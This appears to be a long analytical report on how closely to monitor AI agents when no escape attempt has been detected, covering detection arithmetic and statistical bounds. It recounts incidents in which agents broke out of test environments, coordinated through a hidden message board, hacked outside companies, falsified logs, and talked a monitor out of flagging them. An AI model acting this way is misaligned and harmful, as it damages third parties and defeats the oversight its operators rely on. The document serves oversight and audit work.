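# Setting the oversight of AI agents when no escape attempt has been observed

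## What an empty record is and why it tempts people to watch less

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files, sending messages and using other services. Organisations that run agents limit what the agents may reach or change, and check the logs for signs that an agent has tried to get past those limits. Many organisations have never found such a sign. They have an *empty record*, which means that nobody has detected an attempt. Agents may still have made attempts that went undetected, so it is hard to decide how closely to keep watching them.

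### Agents, their limits and their watchers

Definitions of "agent" vary from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent products using four criteria, without trying to settle the definition. A system had to work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in its environment, and cope with loosely worded instructions across different tasks. In practice, this meant write access to a computer and at least three tool calls made without help, a tool call being one request from the model to run a command or use a service. Write access matters most for oversight because it lets an agent do harm directly, such as by deleting a database, while a chatbot's bad answer mostly does harm when a person acts on it.

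Permissions limit what an agent may do, for example by letting it read a folder but not change it. A sandbox limits where its actions can have an effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that run the model's actions and restrict what those actions can affect outside, in some cases without internet access. Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox for only 9 of the 30 products they studied, though they counted only what developers had made public. Sandboxes can also fail. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months.

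So agents also need monitoring. One way is to have a person approve each action before it runs, which is how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked by default until August 2026. An automated monitor can check actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and blocks actions that look dangerous and that the user did not authorise. A fast filter checks each action that reaches the classifier, and a slower step with written reasoning re-examines only the actions the filter flagged. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Human reviewers can also read logs after a run, either a sample or those a monitor has picked out. Of the 30 products in the index, 12 offered users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they hit a rate limit.

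### Attempts, runs and the basic relation

An *attempt* is an action by which an agent tries to get past a limit on its access or permissions, whatever its motive. "Tries" here does not imply intent. Most of the examples Anthropic gives from its internal incident log are mundane. One agent hit an authentication error and, instead of asking for permission, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness and lists three other possible causes of dangerous actions (honest mistakes, instructions planted by an attacker, and a model with goals of its own). Blocking the action is the defence against all four, so the definition leaves out motive.

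Leaving it out also settles some arguments about what to count. In August 2026 Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security hole during a test. The testing company, Irregular, had given the model internet access by mistake. Irregular said the case involved no "sandbox escape", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also says that none of its models deliberately tried to escape. Both statements can be true, and an organisation that logged only sandbox escapes would have recorded none of these events. They are still attempts, because a model that exploits a weak password to enter a stranger's server is trying to get past a limit on its access.

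The remaining terms are easiest to follow with numbers. Take an imaginary operator, a company whose agents make 10,000 runs a week. A *run* is one session in which an agent works on a task and leaves a log. The *base rate* is the share of runs in which an agent makes an attempt. *Coverage* is the share of runs that a person or a monitor inspects at all, and *detection probability* is the chance that an inspection notices an attempt that is there. Multiplying them gives the number of detections to expect:

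*expected detections = runs × base rate × coverage × detection probability*

Suppose that agents complete 10,000 runs a week, that one run in 1,000 contains an attempt, that the operator inspects 5% of runs, and that an inspection catches 80% of attempts. Each week then has about ten attempts. On average, the inspected runs contain half an attempt, so the operator can expect 0.4 detections a week. About two weeks in three will pass without a detection.

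The operator does not know the base rate, but it does know how many runs there were and what fraction it inspected, and it may have an estimate of its detection probability. Multiplying these three gives the number of *effective inspections*, here 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 400 a week. The 500 inspections the operator carries out each week are therefore equivalent to 400 perfect ones.

The multiplication is valid only if the inspected runs are as likely to contain attempts as the others. This is true of a random sample, but not of runs picked because they looked suspicious. It would not be true of any sample, even a random one, if agents behaved better when they could tell someone was watching.

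At 10,000 runs a week, the operator has plenty of runs, so a long series of zero counts must come from one of the other three factors, unless it is due to luck.

| Why the record is empty | Base rate | Coverage | Detection probability | Attempts per week | Expected detections per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents make no attempts | 0 | 5% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Hardly anyone looks | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 10 | 0.008 |
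| Inspections miss what is there | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% | 10 | 0.01 |

In either of the lower two rows, the operator would wait about two years on average for its first detection, while its agents made a thousand or more attempts. For most of that time, the operator's log would look the same as the log in the top row.

Low coverage is easy to overlook because the runs nobody inspects, such as those of an unregistered agent, may also be missing from the total count of runs. The Paypers reported on a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals in which 82% of enterprises had agents they had not known about. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the result.

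The chance of detecting an attempt depends heavily on who or what is checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. At those rates, if the imaginary operator inspected every run, it would detect 1.4 of the ten attempts each week with human approvers and 8.9 with the classifier. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose in a mock environment, so the human figure may be too low for engineers guarding their own code, though these limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

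The detection probability also depends on the kind of attempt. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 5.7% of artificial data thefts but 17% of real overeager actions. The test included only 52 real actions, which came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed could not be included. Any detection probability that an organisation measures on its own past cases has this bias, which makes the monitor look better than it is.

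### Four claims behind one zero

"There have been no attempts" can stand for four claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and, as Willison (2026) noted, Google have all disclosed that their models got past limits during testing. The boldest claim, that no agent anywhere has made an escape attempt, is therefore false. Many organisations that deploy agents still have empty records of their own.

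The number of organizations with an empty record is uncertain. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in late 2025. In that survey, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, which leaves about half who did not. The survey that The Paypers covered put incidents at nearly two-thirds. Security vendors paid for both surveys, and a "security incident" is not quite the same as an escape attempt, so these figures support only a rough estimate that between a third and a half have seen nothing.

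A narrower claim is that there has been no attempt in this deployment. The operator would like to know whether this is true, but it is a claim about the base rate, which logs don't show. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 53% of respondents said that agents had exceeded their permissions, and only 8% said that agents never do. Many respondents, it seems, would not commit to either answer. Only 16% had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents. Even high confidence may not mean much. In another industry survey, which IT Brief UK reported, 72% of those who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised AI access to data had suffered such an incident within the year.

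By itself, an empty record shows only that nobody has detected an attempt. Anthropic knew of no such incidents in its cybersecurity tests until July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs and found three. By September the count was four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Last, an organisation may mean that it has seen no attempt of the highest severity. When Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions for harm, it used a scale from 0 (a reversible slip in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to the whole company), with deleting rows from a production database as an example of a 7. A firm that reports only events at 7 and above can have nothing to report even when its log contains many *precursors*, lesser events such as probing a blocked service that may come before a serious attempt. Severity also depends partly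 on luck, since the agent that went looking for access tokens might have found nothing or might have found credentials for the payroll system.

People easily mistake one of these claims for another. At the imaginary operator, a dashboard shows no detections at the top severity level. Someone records this in the minutes as "no attempts", and by the budget meeting people are saying that the agents wouldn't try to escape.

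### The case for watching less

The manager who wants to cut monitoring at that meeting has a reasonable argument. Monitoring costs money. Anthropic's classifier uses extra computation on every tool call it checks, and OpenAI says it is now putting significantly more computing power into monitors that read its models' reasoning. Someone also has to configure sandboxes for each new capability, and approvals delay work. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, though the people who switched may have been busier to begin with.

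False alarms are probably the heaviest burden. In a test on 10,000 real actions, Anthropic's full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%. If each of the operator's runs sends 20 actions to such a classifier, it will check 200,000 actions a week and raise about 800 false alarms. At a base rate of one in 1,000 runs, it will also make eight or nine genuine catches. The fast filter alone would raise about 17,000 false alarms. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. Where a person has to examine every alarm, the 800 false ones would take 67 hours a week at five minutes each, which is most of two full-time jobs.

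Some users have already stopped checking each action. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Resilient Cyber, summarising another Anthropic study, reports that new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share passes 40% by the 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the same experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, so some of them have switched from approving each step to supervising the agent, and are not necessarily being careless. And if human approvers catch only about one dangerous command in seven, dropping the approvals loses little protection.

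The argument for watching less is partly right. If the base rate of escape attempts is close to zero, the operator is spending money to find nothing, and the people doing the monitoring could be repairing sandboxes instead. Losses from being wrong are harder to budget for because they come rarely and all at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Union could open investigations of both companies this month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

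The manager infers a low base rate from the empty record, but that record depends on the monitoring. Suppose the operator cuts coverage from 5% to 1% while the agents go on making ten attempts a week. Expected detections fall from 0.4 a week to 0.08, so the log will be even cleaner at the next review and will seem to justify another cut. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has already fallen behind what AI systems can do. If so, detection probability may also be falling without anyone having decided to lower it. The operator therefore has to choose how much to watch without basing that choice on the count of past detections, and without knowing whether the true number of attempts is zero a week or ten.

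## Checking whether the record is really empty

The operator can at least check its record of no escape attempts by reading the logs of past runs. These usually still exist, including those that nobody inspected at the time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, all did this. Each found attempts that it had missed, or had seen but not recognized.

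### OpenAI watched its coding agents, and the trouble came from research

In March 2026 OpenAI had an unusually well-documented clean record. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on one of OpenAI's models had reviewed tens of millions of sessions from its internal coding agents over five months. It covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic, reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end, and sent suspicious ones to people. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of which OpenAI's testers had provoked on purpose. No real session reached the highest severity.

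This record was empty only at the highest level of the scale. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before complying, which counts as an attempt if motive is left out. OpenAI designed the highest level for things like coherent scheming, so an agent that broke out just to finish its task might never have been rated that high. The company also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed.

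In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI classes as a research workload. OpenAI explains in its August technical report on the incident that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on coding use rather than research workloads. The 99.9% figure was a share of coding traffic, so the total did not include the test runs.

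The same thing could happen to the imaginary operator. Suppose that each week it inspects all 10,000 of its coding runs and none of its 500 test runs. A dashboard that counts only coding runs will show 100% coverage, although true coverage is about 95%.

OpenAI also could not have used the record of its coding agents to estimate how often its research agents made such attempts. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate under the instructions and software of its coding product was less than 1% of the rate under the lighter research set-up. If real runs differ by a similar factor, an estimate based on the coding agents would have been about a hundred times too low for the research agents, even if every attempt by the coding agents had been counted.

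Staff noticed some of what was happening. The earliest trace OpenAI has since found dates from 20 April, when agents wrote a file to an internal server meant to supply them with software; later signals were clearer.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet and left messages for one another on the server | An internal team saw an agent using the messages and saw forbidden internet access. The agents carried on. |
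| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and replaced it. |
| 7 July | Began new test runs | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
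| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the intruder out and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents. |
| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's internal systems | A security tool raised an alert. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

A record can look empty because the people who saw an attempt filed it as something else. In this episode, 54 days passed between the first sighting and the alert that ended it. Poor detection explains only part of the delay. On 27 June the responders correctly worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network, but the run continued. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. If asked about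 past attempts, those leaders would have given a different answer from the one the on-call staff could have given.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. Responders had one alert two weeks before the breach and another six days before, but the tests continued or soon resumed. OpenAI has therefore also written new rules on when responders must pause a run.

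The main outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. So their investigation cannot confirm the May and June entries in the table, or the estimate of more than a day's warning.

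Most of the investigators' roughly 1,300 logs also lacked small stretches of activity, and in more than 7% of the logs agents had falsified some of the recorded output. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests aimed at an automated scorer, not at people. They still matter to an auditor, because a log that an agent can alter is weaker evidence no matter whom the agent meant to fool. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with these findings unless the monitors read a different copy.

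There was also so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to give most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making several errors and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits. An organisation planning its own audit should expect to choose between having its staff read a small part of the record and relying on a model to read much more of it.

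### Anthropic's count changed twice

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, and by the next day it had found its first three incidents. Anthropic reported at the time that these went back to April and comprised six runs in which Claude had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but the connection had been left open by mistake in an environment run by an outside testing partner.

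Until then, Anthropic had monitored much the same thing as OpenAI, its internal coding agents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes this monitoring and concedes that it left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of logs afterwards.

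Nobody outside Anthropic reported the incidents either. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. One model had published a malicious package on a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed it in under an hour, but Anthropic learned of this only from its own review. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that agents have stayed within their limits.

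The July count was too low. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which dates from January and brings the total to seven runs. The first review had relied on an AI agent to search the logs, and the agent missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling logs for METR to examine.

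Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million logs with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is reassuring about one kind of attempt. The first pass would probably have missed an agent that never touched the internet, such as one that hunted for access tokens on an internal machine. "Similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out lesser attempts. In August, Anthropic's scans of its recent internal tests had already found models exploiting various faults in the set-up of their sandboxes, though none of these compromised anything outside.

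The two searches also show how easily a base rate changes depending on which runs are counted in the total. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Both figures are based on almost the same events, and a company that wanted to look safe could quote the second. The first is far more useful for deciding how closely to watch cybersecurity tests.

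### What counts as an attempt

In July Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the model's conduct. It ruled out any deliberate escape and said the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, after closer study, Anthropic partly changed its mind. It now thinks the models tended to favour interpretations of the evidence that let them continue, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It also regrets relying on Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

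An organisation that counted only misconduct by the model might therefore have recorded no cases in July and several in September, from the same logs. A count that ignores motive stays at six for those three incidents. This is a practical reason to leave motive out at the audit stage. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to form a view of motive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

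AISI's case raises a different problem of definition, because AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system in an unusual way and stopped the runs within about an hour. A review of all the runs found that 10 of them included unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, the earliest on 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project rejected an agent's malicious code.

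No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, but the agents did exceed the scope of their task. General security monitoring detected the traffic afterwards, as AISI acknowledges, and nothing monitored the exercise itself while it ran.

| Counting rule | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escapes from a sandbox | 0 | 0 |
| Incidents | 4 | 1 |
| Runs containing an attempt | 7 | 10 |
| Separate actions | no total given | 19 |

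Counting runs is best for estimating a base rate, because the denominator is also a number of runs. Counting incidents can understate how widespread the behavior was, since OpenAI's single Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 agents. Counting actions can overstate it, since AISI says most of its 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

The rate in AISI's runs also differs sharply by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 runs, of which nine (about 21%) were affected. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. The overall rate of one in 12 is nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review. The samples are small and the conditions were extreme, with open internet access, safety filters off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible within the rules. Still, an operator that adopts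 a new model or opens a new connection should not expect its old record to apply.

### How many runs an audit has to read

A spot check would probably have left Anthropic's record looking empty. Suppose the company had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random. Each of the six affected runs had a 0.7% chance of falling into the sample, so the chance of missing all six was

*(1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.96*

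About 96 in 100 such checks would have found nothing. A 95% chance of including at least one of the six requires reading a share *f* of the runs, where *(1 − f)⁶ = 0.05*. This gives *f* ≈ 0.39, or about 55,400 runs.

The calculation assumes that anyone who reads a log containing an escape attempt will recognise it. If readers catch only 80% of attempts, *f* × 0.8 has to reach 0.39, so the share of runs to read rises to 49%. If they catch fewer than 39%, even reading every run will not give a 95% chance of finding an attempt.

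When the base rate is higher, a random check needs far fewer logs. At AISI, a random 31 of the 122 runs would have given a 95% chance of including an affected one. At OpenAI, the tests that began in early July involved tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the message board. Even if there were 90,000 agents in all, a random 225 logs would have given a 95% chance of including one of the 1,200. Agents joined over several days, so a check on the first evening would have been less likely to find one. By the end of that week, though, a few people reading research logs at random would almost certainly have found one.

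The number of runs to read depends on the base rate, which the audit is supposed to find out. Auditors can get round this by starting where attempts are most likely. All seven of Anthropic's affected runs took place in environments built by a single partner, and four were runs of the same test. Tasks that agents could not finish are another place to look. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In Anthropic's January incident, the model had made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the set-up kept the run going. Nobody looked at those requests in the log for about seven months.

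### Steps of a retrospective audit

1. List every place where agents run, including tests, training, contractors' systems and anything that staff have set up for themselves. Next to each, write down what monitoring it had and from what date. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have found their gap at this step, before reading a single log.

2. Fix the counting rule in writing before looking at any results. Count runs that contain an attempt, whatever the motive, and keep a separate tally of precursors. Include limits that exist only as instructions, such as the scope of a task, since AISI's agents crossed no other kind.

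3. Check that the logs are complete and that agents could not have changed them. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the shared server and tried to find, in the agents' own logs, the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. An operator can do the same with network records or cloud bills, which agents have less chance to edit.

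4. Reopen old alerts, outages and staff reports, above all those that someone closed as harmless. Ask the people who were on call as well as their managers. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its checks on training environments, where reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

5. Search network records for traffic that should have been impossible, such as a connection to the internet from a sealed sandbox. This is cheap, and it does not depend on how an agent described its actions. Test the search on known cases first, if there are any, and remember that it will miss attempts that stayed inside the organisation.

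6. Read the runs. Use an automated pass over everything from the riskiest settings, starting with tasks that agents could not complete, and add a random sample from everywhere else. Run the automated pass twice, once with the agents' written reasoning and once without it. When Anthropic tried one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation had convinced the monitor as well. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

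7. Bring in someone from outside, and settle the terms before they start. METR's list of what an investigator needs, as reported by The Decoder, includes complete logs, the ability to run the models involved, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Simply preparing for an outside review can help, as it did when Anthropic found its January incident.

8. Extend the search after any discovery. AISI has gone back over about 40,000 earlier test logs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's total was out of date within six weeks, so put a date on every count.

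9. Record the result for each setting separately, as a number of attempts and a number of effective inspections. If the operator reads 20,000 randomly chosen coding runs with a detection probability of 80% and finds nothing, it should write "no attempts in 16,000 effective inspections of coding runs". If it has read none of its test runs, the entry for those should be "not inspected", because a zero there would look like a finding.

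## Calculating what zero observed attempts can rule out

An empty record cannot show that agents never make attempts, but it can rule out high base rates, and the operator can work out how high. Suppose at first that it inspects *n* runs, that its inspections never miss anything, and that each run has the same chance *p* of containing an attempt, independently of the others. One run is clean with probability *1 − p*, so all of them are clean with probability *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean result would have only a 5% chance:

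*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate or had not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for *n* above 30. At 30, it gives 10%, while the exact answer is 9.5%.

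The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one record in 20 would contain no attempts. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied similar arithmetic to safety tests of AI models, partly to defend the tests. A clean result on 299 prompts can rule out a harm rate of 1%, and one well-known benchmark has 520. But 520 clean prompts do little to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one about a 44% chance afterwards.

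### Correcting for unread runs and missed attempts

Real inspections cover only some runs and miss some attempts, so *n* has to be the number of effective inspections:

*upper bound on the base rate ≈ 3 ÷ (runs × coverage × detection probability)*

If the operator's audit found no attempts in 16,000 effective inspections of coding runs, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 16,000, or about one in 5,300.

Multiplying both sides by the number of runs turns the rate into a number of attempts, and the number of runs cancels out:

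*attempts compatible with an empty record ≈ 3 ÷ (coverage × detection probability)*

| Coverage | Detection probability | Attempts compatible with zero detections | As a share of 10,000 runs | As a share of 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 600 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 80% | 75 | 0.75% | 0.0075% |
| 100% | 13.6% (Anthropic's human testers) | 22 | 0.22% | 0.0022% |
| 100% | 50% | 6 | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
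| 100% | 89% (Anthropic's classifier) | 3.4 | 0.034% | 0.00034% |

An operator that reads 1% of its runs and notices half the attempts in them can miss 600 attempts and still have an empty record. If it reads every run, the figure falls to six. At the same 1% coverage, growing from 10,000 runs to a million makes the possible attempt rate a hundred times lower, but there could still be 600 attempts, each of which could do damage. "We have done a million runs without an incident" is therefore much weaker than it sounds unless the operator also reports its coverage and detection probability.

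These figures are for the average number of attempts that a given base rate would produce. When coverage is high, the limit on how many attempts actually took place in a past set of runs is slightly tighter. If an operator reads every run and notices half the attempts, its chance of missing all five of five attempts is about 3%, so it can rule out five.

A longer record helps because it spreads the same 75 attempts over more weeks. At 400 effective inspections a week, the operator needs seven and a half weeks with no observed attempts, or 3,000 inspections, to rule out a base rate of one in 1,000.

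The operator also has to know its detection probability. If it believes the probability is 80% and the truth is 2%, the figure of 75 attempts rises to 3,000, and an empty record would not reveal the mistake. One way to measure the detection probability is to plant fake violations.

### Starting from a prior belief

Drawing up a budget requires a best guess of how many attempts to expect, which the upper bound does not provide. To make that guess, the operator needs a prior, meaning what it believed about the base rate before looking at the record. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the record.

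The usual choice for an unknown rate is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. They act like imaginary past data, with *a* runs that contained an attempt and *b* runs that did not. After *n* clean effective inspections, the operator adds *n* to *b*, and its average estimate of the base rate becomes

*a ÷ (a + b + n)*

Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession sets *a* and *b* to 1, which treats every base rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean inspections, it gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior sets both to ½, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, and gives 0.5/(*n* + 1), about half of Laplace's estimate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used the Jeffreys prior at OpenAI when a type of misbehaviour had a count of zero, because they could not otherwise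 have compared rates as ratios.

Two other priors show how much the choice matters. A confident manager might start from a rate of one in a million and hold that belief as firmly as if it came from a million past runs (*a* = 1, *b* = 999,999). A worried colleague might start from AISI's cybersecurity exercise, in which 10 of 122 runs were affected (*a* = 10, *b* = 112).

| Prior | Expected attempts a week before any inspections | After 400 clean effective inspections | After 16,000 |
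|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 5,000 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Jeffreys | 5,000 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Confident manager | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AISI's exercise | 820 | 190 | 6 |

The highest estimate is about 19,000 times the lowest after one clean week, and still about 600 times the lowest after 40. The manager's estimate has hardly changed by then, because 16,000 inspections are few compared with the million imaginary ones it started from. Even the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates differ by a factor of two throughout, although both priors are meant to express ignorance.

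Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) conclude in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that an analyst should put real information into the prior, since different "ignorant" priors can lead to conflicting recommendations. That seems right, but there is little real information about AI agents. AISI's exercise ran with safety filters off, and an operator's coding runs may be nothing like it. The analyst should therefore do the calculation with several priors. The choice of prior matters only if the manager's and the colleague's lead to different decisions, in which case the people deciding should know that their decision depends on it.

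Winkler and colleagues also warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. Suppose the operator has five settings, each with the same number of runs and 1,000 clean effective inspections. Each setting has an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, and adding the five bounds gives 15 in 1,000. But if every setting were at its bound, the chance of all five records being empty would be about three in ten million. The correct 95% bound on the sum is 3 in 1,000, the same as for a single setting.

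### Rates too low to show by testing

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software, which is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures can prove. For an observer who starts with no prior belief, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Likewise, after 16,000 clean effective inspections, the operator has about an even chance that the next 16,000 will be clean.

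A strong prior can support a claim that the test results alone can't, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on the prior. In one example, someone has tested a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that its median time to failure is a million hours. Before the test, they would already have had to believe that the system had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours.

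In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Agents are easier to test than aircraft because runs are short and many can happen at once. Suppose the operator wants an upper bound of one attempt in a million runs, which at 10,000 runs a week would mean about one attempt every two years. It needs three million effective inspections. At 400 a week that takes 144 years, but if the operator inspects every run with a detection probability of 80%, it takes about seven years. A developer with hundreds of millions of logs, as Anthropic has, could reach three million using existing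 runs. The remaining difficulties for such a company are the quality of the inspections and whether the old runs still resemble the new ones.

Both pairs of authors considered whether other evidence could make up the shortfall. Littlewood and Strigini allow several kinds and think each helps a little:

- **Track record.** If a developer's last eight models all behaved well, and nothing else is known, Laplace's rule gives the ninth a 90% chance of doing so. This also assumes that the ninth is the same sort of thing as the first eight, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.
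- **Structure.** An engineer can sometimes work out the reliability of a whole system from its parts. If a sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100 and a monitor misses one in 100, then one in 10,000 gets past both, provided that the failures are independent.
- **Proof.** A mathematical proof can show that a design has some property, such as never opening a connection without permission. It applies to a description of the system, and the real system may differ.

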